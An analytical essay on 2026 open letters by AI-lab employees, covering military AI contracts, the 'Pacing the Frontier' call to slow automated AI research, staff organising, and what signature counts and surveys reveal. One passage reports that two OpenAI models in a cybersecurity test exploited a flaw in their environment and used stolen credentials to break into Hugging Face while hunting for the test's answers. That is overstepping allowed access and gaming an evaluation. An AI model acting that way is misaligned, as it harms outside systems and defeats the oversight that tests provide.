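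### What Google and OpenAI staff wanted each other to know

Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided" in February 2026 to send a message to each other as well as to their own managers. Anthropic had just refused the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the signers feared that their companies would each give in because each expected the other to. According to TechRadar, they wrote the letter to "create shared understanding and solidarity".

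More than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed by the evening of 26 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). That was about 0.1% of the staff of Google's parent company and at least 0.4% of OpenAI's. The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, verified signers' employment but let them hide their names. Engadget soon counted over 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous. The total had reached nearly 900 by 10 March, when Fortune reported that employees of rival AI companies had also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the government.

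On Friday 27 February Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. That afternoon he told a staff meeting that an agreement was emerging with the Pentagon, and the two sides reached it within hours (Goldman 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). President Trump had just ordered an end to Anthropic's government contracts.

The signers had been right about the Pentagon's tactics, but executives did the negotiating. Engineers at Google now knew that some engineers at OpenAI agreed with them, but Google's managers could not tell from this whether OpenAI's managers would refuse. The following day, everyone knew that OpenAI's managers had not refused.

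### Two contracts

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out terms under which the Pentagon could use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". The models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control. OpenAI would run them only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and cleared staff involved. The company said these terms protected its red lines better than Anthropic's original contract had.

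Critics thought the word "lawful" left a loophole. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can legally buy data about Americans from brokers and analyse it with AI (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). The Pentagon could therefore do something close to mass surveillance without breaking the law or, perhaps, the contract.

OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording on 2 March that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman admitted the original deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". The change was a real improvement on surveillance, one of the letter's two subjects. Employees had objected to the deal, but customers were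 also boycotting ChatGPT, which gave Altman a commercial reason to calm them. The protest as a whole probably produced the new wording, but nobody can tell how much the letter contributed.

OpenAI also lost Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its work on hardware and robotics. She resigned over the deal.

Google employees tried again in April, when more than 580 of them signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse classified military work. The company confirmed a Pentagon deal the next day, according to The Next Web, though The Decoder dates the signing to the day of the letter. Either way, the deal was nearly finished before the letter arrived, so the signers could have succeeded only by making Google withdraw from it.

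| Term | OpenAI, after 2 March | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | Contract prohibits deliberate surveillance | Contract advises against mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Contract advises against them without appropriate human oversight |
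| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps control | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

Google also gave up any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Nolan that Google's deal appeared "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. But OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and the rest could weaken the terms it quotes.

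Google withdrew in February from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reports. The withdrawal came before the April letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. The withdrawal suggests that Google would still turn down a specific weapons project while selling general access to its models, although an engineer would have no way to see how the Pentagon used that access on a classified network.

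### Why Google could ignore its staff

About a thousand Google employees eventually signed the April letter, compared with several thousand in the Maven protest of 2018. Former and current employees told Nolan that they had less power this time because Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder. They also cited layoffs, which had made people more cautious, and managers' hopes that AI would replace some engineers. A researcher at Google DeepMind said that some colleagues did not know about the letter, because the company had never clearly told them about the deal.

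Refusing the Pentagon had also become much riskier. Google lost a contract when it gave up Maven, but when Anthropic refused in 2026, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products. Google's leaders could reasonably fear the same punishment, and they could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. Staff would have had to threaten Google with something worse, and their letter did not include a threat to resign.

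Some of them did leave. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He wrote in July that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign, and that he had resigned in June because it did. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher, left in early October and told the BBC that Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified work. Liguori left later that month. She objected to Google's work with both the Israeli and American militaries and urged remaining colleagues to "stay human", according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*.

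The employees who resigned gave up far more than they would have by signing a letter, and they warned outsiders that Google might not know how the military used its models. But they left one at a time over about five months, so Google could replace them individually. Google is not known to have changed the contract after any of these departures. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI staff had threatened to leave together, and the company could not have replaced them all.

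### Asking Washington for a way to slow down

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, made its request to the government instead of to management. The three-paragraph statement on its website begins by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this "is not guaranteed". The leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which means having AI systems design and train their successors. The signers can't predict how much faster progress would then become, but they see "a real risk" that it would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

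The signers say society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. They say each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow all of them together. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This effort would build on existing work to monitor new models.

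They do not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they do not say what the tools should be. Others have made suggestions, some of which Zvi collected. Tim Fist, who works on AI policy, would start with transparency, government expertise and better enforcement of limits on chip exports. Researchers at MIRI have shown that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer records enough about how it ran them. In principle, an inspector could then rerun a sample of a company's declared work and check that the results match. Dean Ball, one of the signers at OpenAI, thinks an agreement could begin with just the US and China.

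### The breach and the wording

A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models were involved in an attack on Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in their test environment and then used stolen credentials. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible.

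The breach probably made people more willing to sign, but the idea predated it. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause and warned about automated research. The July text covers the same subject and does not mention the breach. The researcher David Krueger told Nolan that many people probably felt "a general sense of uneasiness" with many causes.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it the day it came out, and that Altman said soon afterwards that OpenAI had helped shape its language, though he did not say which parts. Anthropic noted that its chief executive had signed.

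The wording was a request to develop the option, so people who disagreed about a lot could sign it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that the tools would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate "to survive".

Nate Soares of MIRI went through the text clause by clause and found it too soft. He objected most to the opening, which he compared to engineers praising the commutes a bridge could allow while disagreeing over whether it will collapse. He also thought readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, when some signers meant human extinction. He would have asked for an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Zvi agreed this was better but thought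 many signers would have refused to sign if the text had said "stop", and he defended the ambiguity as deliberate.

I think Soares is right about what officials could miss. Someone who reads the letter as a request for better security might fund better security and consider the matter settled.

### Five months later

The list grew very little after its first week. It gained only about 60 names between 2 August and November, when Pielemeier (2026) counted 1,386 in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, which compares the letter with three others on AI governance. Growth may have slowed simply because most employees willing to sign had already heard about the letter.

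Politicians and companies took up the word "pacing". On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier labs to agree on a pacing framework and set it up immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). This put the responsibility back on the companies. The employees had asked the government to help because no lab could slow down alone, and an agreement among the labs might also break competition law. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, had mentioned the competition law problem.

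On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators a place inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. This is the clearest promise that followed the letter, but it addresses a different problem. Evaluators inside a lab can tell the public how dangerous a model is and how fast the work is going, but they can't make a competitor slow down. They would still be useful in any later agreement, because each side would need a way to check on the others.

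Independent evaluators quickly asked for more precise terms. More than 200 people signed a September letter on minimum conditions for this kind of access, and another 141 signed a set of principles for AI evaluation in October. Pielemeier, who directs the human rights group Global Network Initiative, found that all the letters he compared included a call for independent oversight. He also found that few people had signed more than one, which he blamed on poor coordination between the groups. A company could choose to respond to only the least demanding letter.

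The government's main action on AI safety that month was the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. The six companies that signed it agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. These measures apply within each company, whereas the employees had asked for tools that would work across companies and countries. The administration had been restricting the release of some advanced models since before July, so its attention to AI safety did not depend on the letter.

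The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Representative Ted Lieu connected the letter to a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch". Congress is not known to have passed that bill or any other in response. No grant or research budget for pacing tools has been publicly credited to the letter either. Such funding is what the signers most directly asked for, and it would be the easiest result to recognise. The 2015 letter on research priorities was followed within days by $10 million from Musk, but governments usually need at least a budget cycle to provide money, so five months is too early to call the request a failure.

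The letter may also have helped officials justify acting, an effect that is harder to record. Another reader of Zvi's post, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said such statements are useful because officials know they don't understand the subject and can point to credible names. This is one person's experience, but it fits how officials used the extinction statement in 2023.

### Whether the employer's approval helps

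Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to the July letter, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web reports two other objections, that China would not wait and that large labs may want rules to hold back smaller labs.

Sinofsky's reply is unfair to most of the signers, who do not run labs, but it is a fair challenge to Amodei. He could answer that a lab that stopped alone would give the lead to less careful rivals, but he could still have promised to slow down if named competitors agreed to the same terms. Neither he nor Altman did so when the letter came out, though such a promise would have carried little risk if they were right that nobody else would stop.

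An employee's signature is weaker evidence of her beliefs when her company approves of the text. Someone at Anthropic who signs what her chief executive has signed may be worried, or she may want to look loyal. Because OpenAI helped with the wording, it is also unclear from the text what its employees would have asked for without the company's help. Signatures from Meta are slightly better evidence. Its chief scientist signed, but on the same day Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

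The approval of OpenAI and Anthropic probably made the letter more useful in Washington, though it weakened the letter as evidence of what individual employees thought. Officials may expect companies to fight any limit on their work, and if the companies do, officials can quote the endorsement back to them. Company approval would have been worthless in the Pentagon dispute, where the signers were asking management to change its mind.

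Management can also withdraw its support. A company that endorses developing a brake may object when a government wants to use it, and the July signers did not promise to do anything if that happened.

### The case for staff organisations

In November 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that employees should organise so that they can act on such letters. It mentions the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that already supports interested employees. Members would not have to form an officially recognised union. US labour law protects "concerted activity", in which two or more workers act together over their working conditions, so a company may not fire people for joining such a group or planning demands with it.

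Many safety demands, such as those about whistleblower protection or the size of the safety team, could count as demands about working conditions. Automated AI research is a particularly good subject for such demands because it would replace the researchers themselves. Staff could still strike over other safety issues, but the law would not protect them from dismissal. According to the blog, this hardly matters, since top researchers are so valuable that no company would want to fire dozens of them.

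The most original part of the argument is that staff at rival labs could coordinate. Suppose OpenAI's managers say they must build a "looped transformer" because Anthropic will build one otherwise. Such a model processes information repeatedly through the same layers and may leave people less written reasoning to check. A staff group at OpenAI could ask its counterpart at Anthropic to strike if Anthropic tried to build one. If both groups committed to striking, neither company would have to fear that the other would build one, and staff would have achieved what the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" could not.

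Staff groups could also hold companies to their September promises, for example by demanding a date for admitting outside evaluators. They could defend colleagues too. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October over an alleged leak about looped transformers, and Astral Codex Ten says the accusations now seem false.

The blog concedes several legal limits in its footnotes:

- A company does not have to bargain with an informal group. It must bargain with a union that wins a majority in a secret ballot, but such a union has less freedom to campaign on matters outside the workplace.
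- Companies can replace workers while they are on strike.
- The end of the world probably would not count as a working condition, because it would harm everyone else just as much.
- The pact over looped transformers might be illegal, especially if it looked like a secret deal between Altman and Amodei.

Competition law gives workers more freedom to make agreements with one another than it gives companies. If executives used their staff to arrange a slowdown, a court could treat the slowdown as an agreement between competitors. The employer approval that made "Pacing the Frontier" easy to sign would then be a liability.

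US law also does not protect supervisors, so it may not cover some of the people who would matter most, such as researchers who direct large teams. Liguori and her colleagues in London work under British law, which has its own rules on strikes and ballots. A pact between OpenAI and Anthropic would not bind Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the blog admits.

The blog's confidence about dismissal needs more support. Google's staff said in 2026 that layoffs and automation had weakened them, and according to the blog itself, AI could start making researchers obsolete within a year. A few famous scientists may be almost irreplaceable, but a strike would also need people the company could replace.

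A staff organisation might not put safety first. It would answer to its members, most of whom own shares or hope to, and who may care more about pay and job security than about evaluators. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their full bargaining power to bring back their chief executive, which also protected the value of their shares. A safety group would have to persuade many of the same people to strike for something that could make those shares worth less. Two employees are enough to get some legal protection, but OpenAI could easily run without them.

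## Counts, interviews and surveys of who signs and why

A list of signatures is a poor guide to what people believe, which a staff organisation would need to know about its members before calling a strike. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signers of the March 2023 pause letter why they had signed. Many had not expected a pause, and most did not fear an apocalypse.

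### Asking the signers of the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec did the study for a course as MIT students. They emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses, then nearly every early signer connected to MIT, since they expected mail from an MIT address to get through. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, a response rate of 26%, and they spoke to 21 people.

The others could fill in a form. Those who chose the longer version explained why they had signed and what they had hoped for, and rated statements from 1 to 5. One statement was that a moratorium on AI was necessary, and another was that it would happen. Separating the two was sensible because a person can want a pause without expecting one.

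Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a British research company, did not believe any signer really expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer hadn't read the whole letter.

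The letter's signatories signed mainly to draw attention to the risks. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

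They worried mostly about the present or the near future: false information, fraud, people becoming attached to chatbots, lost jobs, and power concentrating in a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was an exception. He argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. All of them believed that AI development was moving too fast and that the free market could not be trusted to manage it alone.

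This is a weak sample. The paper was coursework and was not peer reviewed, three-quarters of the people contacted did not take part, and MIT is over-represented. At least one of the 37 contributors, a former Microsoft executive, had not signed the letter. Contributors approved how the paper represented them, which guards against misquotation but gave them a chance to tone down what they had said.

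The timing is also a problem, because most of the interviews took place in late April and early May 2023, when the letter had already drawn heavy criticism and no lab had paused. By then, someone who had quietly hoped for a pause in March might prefer to remember that they hadn't expected one.

It is also hard to guess how the low response rate biased the results. Signers who agreed with every word had less to explain to a student, but the most frightened may have been the most eager to talk. According to MIT News, Wired nevertheless reported that "relatively few" of the people who signed were worried about a looming threat to humanity. That may be true of the 37 who responded, but their answers don't establish it for the tens of thousands who signed.

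The study does show that people can sign a letter without agreeing with it, because a few clear cases are enough to establish that. Such cases are probably not very rare. If only 1% of all signers disagreed with most of the letter, a random group of 37 would contain two or more of them about one time in twenty. The students' group wasn't random, but it did contain two such signers, Vardi and Baeza-Yates.

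### What a signature is evidence of

Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, told the students that nobody agrees with everything in a document like this: "You weigh it up." A signer asks whether it would be better for the text to appear with his name or without it, rather than checking each sentence against his own beliefs.

A signature on the pause letter is therefore decent evidence that the signer wanted AI development to slow down, but poor evidence that they wanted governments to stop it for six months. Someone who is sure no pause will happen risks little by calling for one. Some signers might have refused if a government had been about to impose the moratorium, and we can't tell from the list how many.

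The Decoder argued from the signers' comments under the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 that signing didn't mean agreement, and a copy of the letter saved on its first day has plenty of examples. One engineer at Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. A manager there called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". At OpenAI, one signer thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development, while another wanted the United States to keep its lead.

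This disagreement does less damage than the one over the pause letter. All four of these people could honestly want the tools that the July letter requested, but Vardi could not honestly have said that he wanted the pause.

Only 70 of the 1,134 signers left a comment, so the comments, like the students' interviews, are not a random sample. Nearly a fifth of the signers from Meta left a comment, compared with fewer than one in twenty from Anthropic. Anthropic had endorsed the letter, so perhaps its employees felt less need to explain themselves.

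### Who signed *Pacing the Frontier*

The copy of the list has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, so 24% of the signers were anonymous. It gives an employer for every signer, including the anonymous ones.

| Employer as listed | Signers | Share of the list | Anonymous, approximately | Share of staff, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 24% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 18% | 3% |
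| Google | 191 | 17% | 35% | At most 2% of Google DeepMind |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Others | 18 | 2% | 17% | Unknown |

The staff shares for the first three companies come from Andrew Trask, whose figures Zvi reproduces. Trask counted signatures that evening, when there were slightly more, and divided each company's total by the number of people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind.

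LinkedIn is a rough source, but its count of 5,567 Anthropic employees is close to the figure of around 5,300 in TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, which is based on the company's stock-market filing. Either number makes the signers about a tenth of the staff. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* puts technical employees at 56% of the workforce, which is roughly 3,000 people. Even if every signer had a technical job, fewer than one in five of Anthropic's technical staff had signed by that day.

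The Google figure is less reliable as a count of Google DeepMind's staff, because most of the signers gave their employer only as Google, and some of those work on cloud services or other products. The 191 signers are about one in a thousand of all Google employees.

The organisers of the missile-defence pledge published the share of people who signed, but organisers of AI letters have mostly published only totals, leaving outsiders to work out the shares. Support looks larger as a total of 1,134 than as 4% of the staff at three companies, though both figures are accurate. Neither shows what the other 96% think, since many of them may never have seen the letter before it was published.

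The signers were also more senior than a random 4% would be. Zvi points out that far more than 4% of the best-known people at these companies signed. The signers include three chief scientists and several of Anthropic's co-founders, who give the list most of its standing. Many other entries list only "Member of Technical Staff", a title that Anthropic and OpenAI use for engineers and researchers with very different levels of experience. Recruiters and account executives also signed; they can judge the mood in their company but have no special knowledge of how to slow down automated research.

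### Concentration and anonymity

Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that signers came from nearly a dozen companies. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied 76% of them, so the list is less varied than the number of companies suggests. A standard measure of concentration squares each company's share, adds the squares and divides one by the total. For this list it comes to about three, so the list is about as varied as one split equally among three companies.

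Signatures from one company are not independent. Anthropic's employees work with the same evidence and talk to each other, and many joined because they were already worried about AI. An official therefore learns much less from the five-hundredth Anthropic signature than from the fiftieth Meta signature. Without Anthropic, 601 signers remain, which is still a lot. The absence of xAI, which Zvi also noticed, is harder to make up for, because the letter's goal was to get every leading company to slow down together.

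A letter on a different subject can draw most of its signers from a different company. Of the first 450 or so signers of "We Will Not Be Divided", the February letter about military AI, almost 400 worked at Google, according to Engadget. Google's size alone doesn't explain the change, since it was also much larger than OpenAI in July. Who signs seems to depend heavily on whom the organisers know and whose employer is in the news.

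The rate of anonymity varies too, and it seems to rise when signers oppose their own employer. About a quarter of the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* signed anonymously, although two of the main companies had endorsed it. About half signed anonymously in February, when staff were asking their managers to refuse the Pentagon. Paoli (2025) reported in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI* that in late 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees backed a letter saying the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage". They did not publish their names. Three letters are too few to prove the pattern, and organisers' rules differ. Fear of the employer can't be the whole explanation, because around 128 people at Anthropic anonymously signed a letter their chief executive had signed, perhaps to avoid strangers online or because they might want to work elsewhere.

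An anonymous signature adds to the total but carries very little authority, because readers can't look up what the signer knows. Colleagues also can't tell whom to talk to. But requiring names will exclude the people with the most to lose. A pseudonym can sometimes avoid the problem. One OpenAI researcher is listed as "Roon", the name he is well known by online. He said he had signed with his real name and that the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler.

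A signer whose name is known may still have a financial stake in the outcome. About 96% of Anthropic's staff owned shares worth more than $1 million when the company went public in November 2026, according to data reported in Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*. It's unclear how readers should weigh this, because a slowdown could lower the shares' value, but rules that protected the leading companies could raise it.

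### Signers and the rest of the field

Surveys can show how common a view is among people who didn't sign a pledge, which lists of signatories can't. AI Impacts, a research group, ran the largest useful one in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes it. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those it reached.

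The median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more. These estimates fit the students' interviews better than they may seem to, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance does not "envision" an apocalypse but could reasonably sign CAIS's extinction statement.

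The survey also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose slower, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster. People who signed the pause letter to slow AI down therefore belonged to a large minority of the field. The 2015 letter was much closer to the majority view, since 70% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought safety research should have a higher priority, up from 49% when AI Impacts first asked in 2016.

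How well a long list of experts represents its field depends on what they are signing. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. The signers of the 2018 weapons pledge were typical of the field in what they refused, but a pledge against all military work would have attracted a much narrower group.

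These surveys share a weakness with the letters: people choose whether to take part. A researcher with strong feelings about AI risk may be more willing to answer forty minutes of questions about it. Survey researchers at least ask everyone the same question and record the people who say no. AI Impacts also surveyed published authors, many of them academics or students, almost three years before *Pacing the Frontier*. Models improved greatly in between, so the 2023 answers are a fair benchmark for the pause letter but a poor one for the 2026 letter.

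### Counting papers and citations

Standing is hard to measure, but researchers have tried to do so in the debates over climate change and COVID-19. In *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) listed 1,372 researchers who had either helped write a major United Nations climate report or signed a public statement about climate change. They classified 903 as convinced that people had caused most of the recent warming and 472 as unconvinced, with a few in both groups. They then used Google Scholar to count each person's climate publications.

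About 80% of the researchers unconvinced of human-caused warming had published fewer than 20 climate papers, compared with fewer than 10% of the convinced. Among researchers with at least 20 such papers, the convinced had written an average of 119 and the unconvinced 60. Only one of the 50 most published researchers was unconvinced. Anderegg and colleagues concluded that 97% to 98% of the most active climate researchers accepted the main claims about human-caused warming.

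Other surveys and reviews of the literature have found similar agreement, so the conclusion is sound. The method is easier to criticize. The United Nations panel picks its authors partly for their publications, which gave the convinced group an advantage in publication counts. Saffron O'Neill and Max Boykoff objected that the two categories grouped together people with quite different views. Some of the statements were also about policy, such as whether to cut emissions under the Kyoto Protocol, and a scientist can accept the physics but reject the treaty. Anderegg and colleagues had to assume that signers believed what they signed, so they would have misclassified Vardi.

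In *Citation Impact and Social Media Visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow Signatories* (2022), Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis checked how many of the main signers of two rival texts from October 2020 were among the top 2% most cited scientists in their fields. Signers of the Great Barrington Declaration wanted to protect the people most vulnerable to COVID-19 and let everyone else live normally. Signers of the John Snow Memorandum called that approach dangerous and supported restrictions.

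| | Great Barrington | John Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Main signers | 47 | 34 |
| Top-cited, over their career or in 2019 | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Top-cited in a random 30 of the other scientists who signed | 5 | 3 |
| Main signers with a personal Twitter account, April 2021 | 19 | 34 |

The main signers were about equally distinguished, but the John Snow group was far more visible on Twitter. Ioannidis suggested that this visibility helped make its view look dominant.

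The figures can't show whether one view really was dominant. If 900 of a field's 1,000 top scientists held one view and 100 held the other, and each side recruited 20 of them for its list, the two lists would look equally impressive even though one side was nine times as large. Only a survey of the whole field could reveal the difference. Critics also pointed out that Ioannidis had written a well-known COVID-19 study with Jay Bhattacharya, who wrote the Great Barrington Declaration with two others. They also disliked his use of the "Kardashian index", a ratio of Twitter followers to citations that a biologist had invented as a joke.

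The same imaginary field explains why citations can't settle the arguments between AI's most famous scientists. Hinton and Bengio signed the October 2026 letter and LeCun didn't, but all three are among the most cited computer scientists alive. Citations are even less useful for judging employees of frontier labs, whose best work is often secret. An engineer who has trained several leading models may have fewer publications than a second-year professor but know far more about how soon the next model will arrive.

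### The Oregon Petition

A petition can collect many signatures but few from experts in its subject. The Oregon Petition, which the biochemist Arthur Robinson began circulating in 1998, urged the United States to reject the Kyoto Protocol and denied that there was convincing evidence of catastrophic warming. It eventually had 31,487 signers, including 9,029 with doctorates. Anyone with a university degree in a scientific subject could sign, which made more than 10 million Americans eligible. By the petition's own count, 39 of the signers were climatologists.

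The mailing included an article laid out to look like one from the journal of the National Academy of Sciences. A covering letter from a former president of the academy strengthened that impression. The academy's council publicly denied any connection, but some people may have signed because they thought the request came from the academy.

*Scientific American* later took a random sample of 30 of the 1,400 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science, and identified 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six would no longer sign it, three did not remember it, one had died and five did not reply. Only one of the eleven was an active climate researcher. The sample is tiny, but the check took little effort and anyone could repeat it on an AI letter.

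The pause letter ended up with 31,810 signers by its own counter, almost exactly as many as the Oregon list. The two lists differ only in the names near the top. The pause letter's early signers included Bengio, Russell and other leading AI researchers, whereas about 0.1% of the Oregon signers were climatologists. A politician who quotes only the total leaves out the researchers' names, which were the pause letter's best evidence.

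### False names and how organisers check

Pranksters added Geri Halliwell of the Spice Girls to the Oregon Petition and listed her as having a doctorate. Journalists found a "Dr Johnny Bananas" among the medical signers of the Great Barrington Declaration. The pause letter briefly and falsely listed Xi Jinping and Sam Altman, whose company was the letter's target. It also listed LeCun, who announced that he hadn't signed it and disagreed with its premise.

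A few false names hardly change a total of thousands, but they let opponents dismiss the real ones. LeCun's false signature was the most harmful of the three because, unlike Xi's, it was believable, and his support would have been important news.

After the launch, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) temporarily stopped showing new signatures while it caught up on checking them. This may explain why Struckman and Kupiec report more than 50,000 signatures within two months, well above the number the counter later showed. FLI now checks every published signature through email confirmation, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or found a public statement that they signed.

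CAIS required signers of its 2023 extinction statement to confirm their work email addresses. It also refused to list people below a certain level of prominence, since the organisers thought a shorter list would have more authority. Both steps took time, and a supporter complained that new names were appearing too slowly while public attention was fading. A helper replied that the team was working around the clock. CAIS still has a page for signers whose confirmation links have expired, where it apologises and calls the confirmation step important for "signatory integrity".

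Other campaigns have made the check quicker. The Leiden Declaration's *Verify by Email* describes a form that sends each signer a single-use link, which expires after 20 minutes. Signers who use an institutional address can have a badge next to their signature, and the site suggests their affiliation from a list of academic domains.

These checks show only that someone with access to a particular inbox clicked a link, not that the person read the text, agrees with it or knows anything about the subject. Vardi would have passed all of them. Using a work address also creates a risk for employees, because a company can usually read the email on its own systems. Managers may learn who signed from a confirmation message, even if the signers are publicly listed as "Anonymous". Organisers of a letter that criticises an employer therefore need another way to confirm where people work, and signers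 have to trust them to keep that information secret.

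## The theory of conditional signing

An engineer who trusts a letter's organisers to keep her name secret still has to decide whether she wants it published. Her answer may depend on how many colleagues' names will appear with hers, which she usually can't know when she signs. If everyone waits to find out, a view that most of them share may never become public.

### How an open letter stalls

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He assumed that each person will join a crowd once a certain number of others have joined, and that this number differs from person to person. In his example, 100 people are in a square. The first will riot alone, the second needs one other rioter, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins him, and soon all 100 are rioting.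 If the second person needed two others instead of one, the first would break a window and nobody would follow.

The two crowds are almost identical, so an observer can't work out from the result what most people in them wanted. The same is true of a short list of signatures. Suppose a lab has 100 engineers, and a letter criticising the company is going round:

- 5 will sign even if they are alone,
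- 25 will appear only beside at least 20 others,
- 40 will appear only beside at least 50 others, and
- 30 will never sign.

Seventy of the engineers would sign an open letter if enough others did, but it gets only five signatures. Five engineers sign immediately, and the next 25 would each sign only if at least 20 others already had, so the letter stops at five.

Even a survey showing wide agreement wouldn't get people to start signing the letter again, and the first signers can't count on support from colleagues who privately agree with them. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) cites a laboratory study in which people who had conformed under pressure later criticised a lone dissenter in public. People who attack a critic may only be protecting their own reputations.

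G(n) is the number of engineers willing to appear on a list of n names. It is 5 for lists of up to 20 names, 30 for lists of 21 to 50, and 70 for longer lists. A list is stable when G(n) = n, because everyone on it is content and nobody else wants to join. This happens at 5, 30 and 70 names. An open letter starts with no names and gains them one at a time, so it stops at 5. Everyone on the two longer lists would be content, but the letter can't reach them through single signatures. Cashman calls the point where the letter stops the exposure barrier.

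### Refunds, bonuses and escrows

Economists had already studied a similar problem in fundraising. Suppose a filmmaker needs $20,000 for a documentary. Each supporter pays into a fund, and the filmmaker gets the money only if the fund reaches $20,000 by a deadline. Otherwise everyone gets a refund. This is called an assurance contract, and Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed in 1989 that voluntary contributions can fund worthwhile projects under arrangements of this kind.

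The refund means nobody loses money on a film that never gets made. But a supporter may still hold back, hoping others will pay, or may not bother with an appeal she expects to fail. In 1998 Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy for the second problem, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser returns the money and adds a bonus if the appeal fails.

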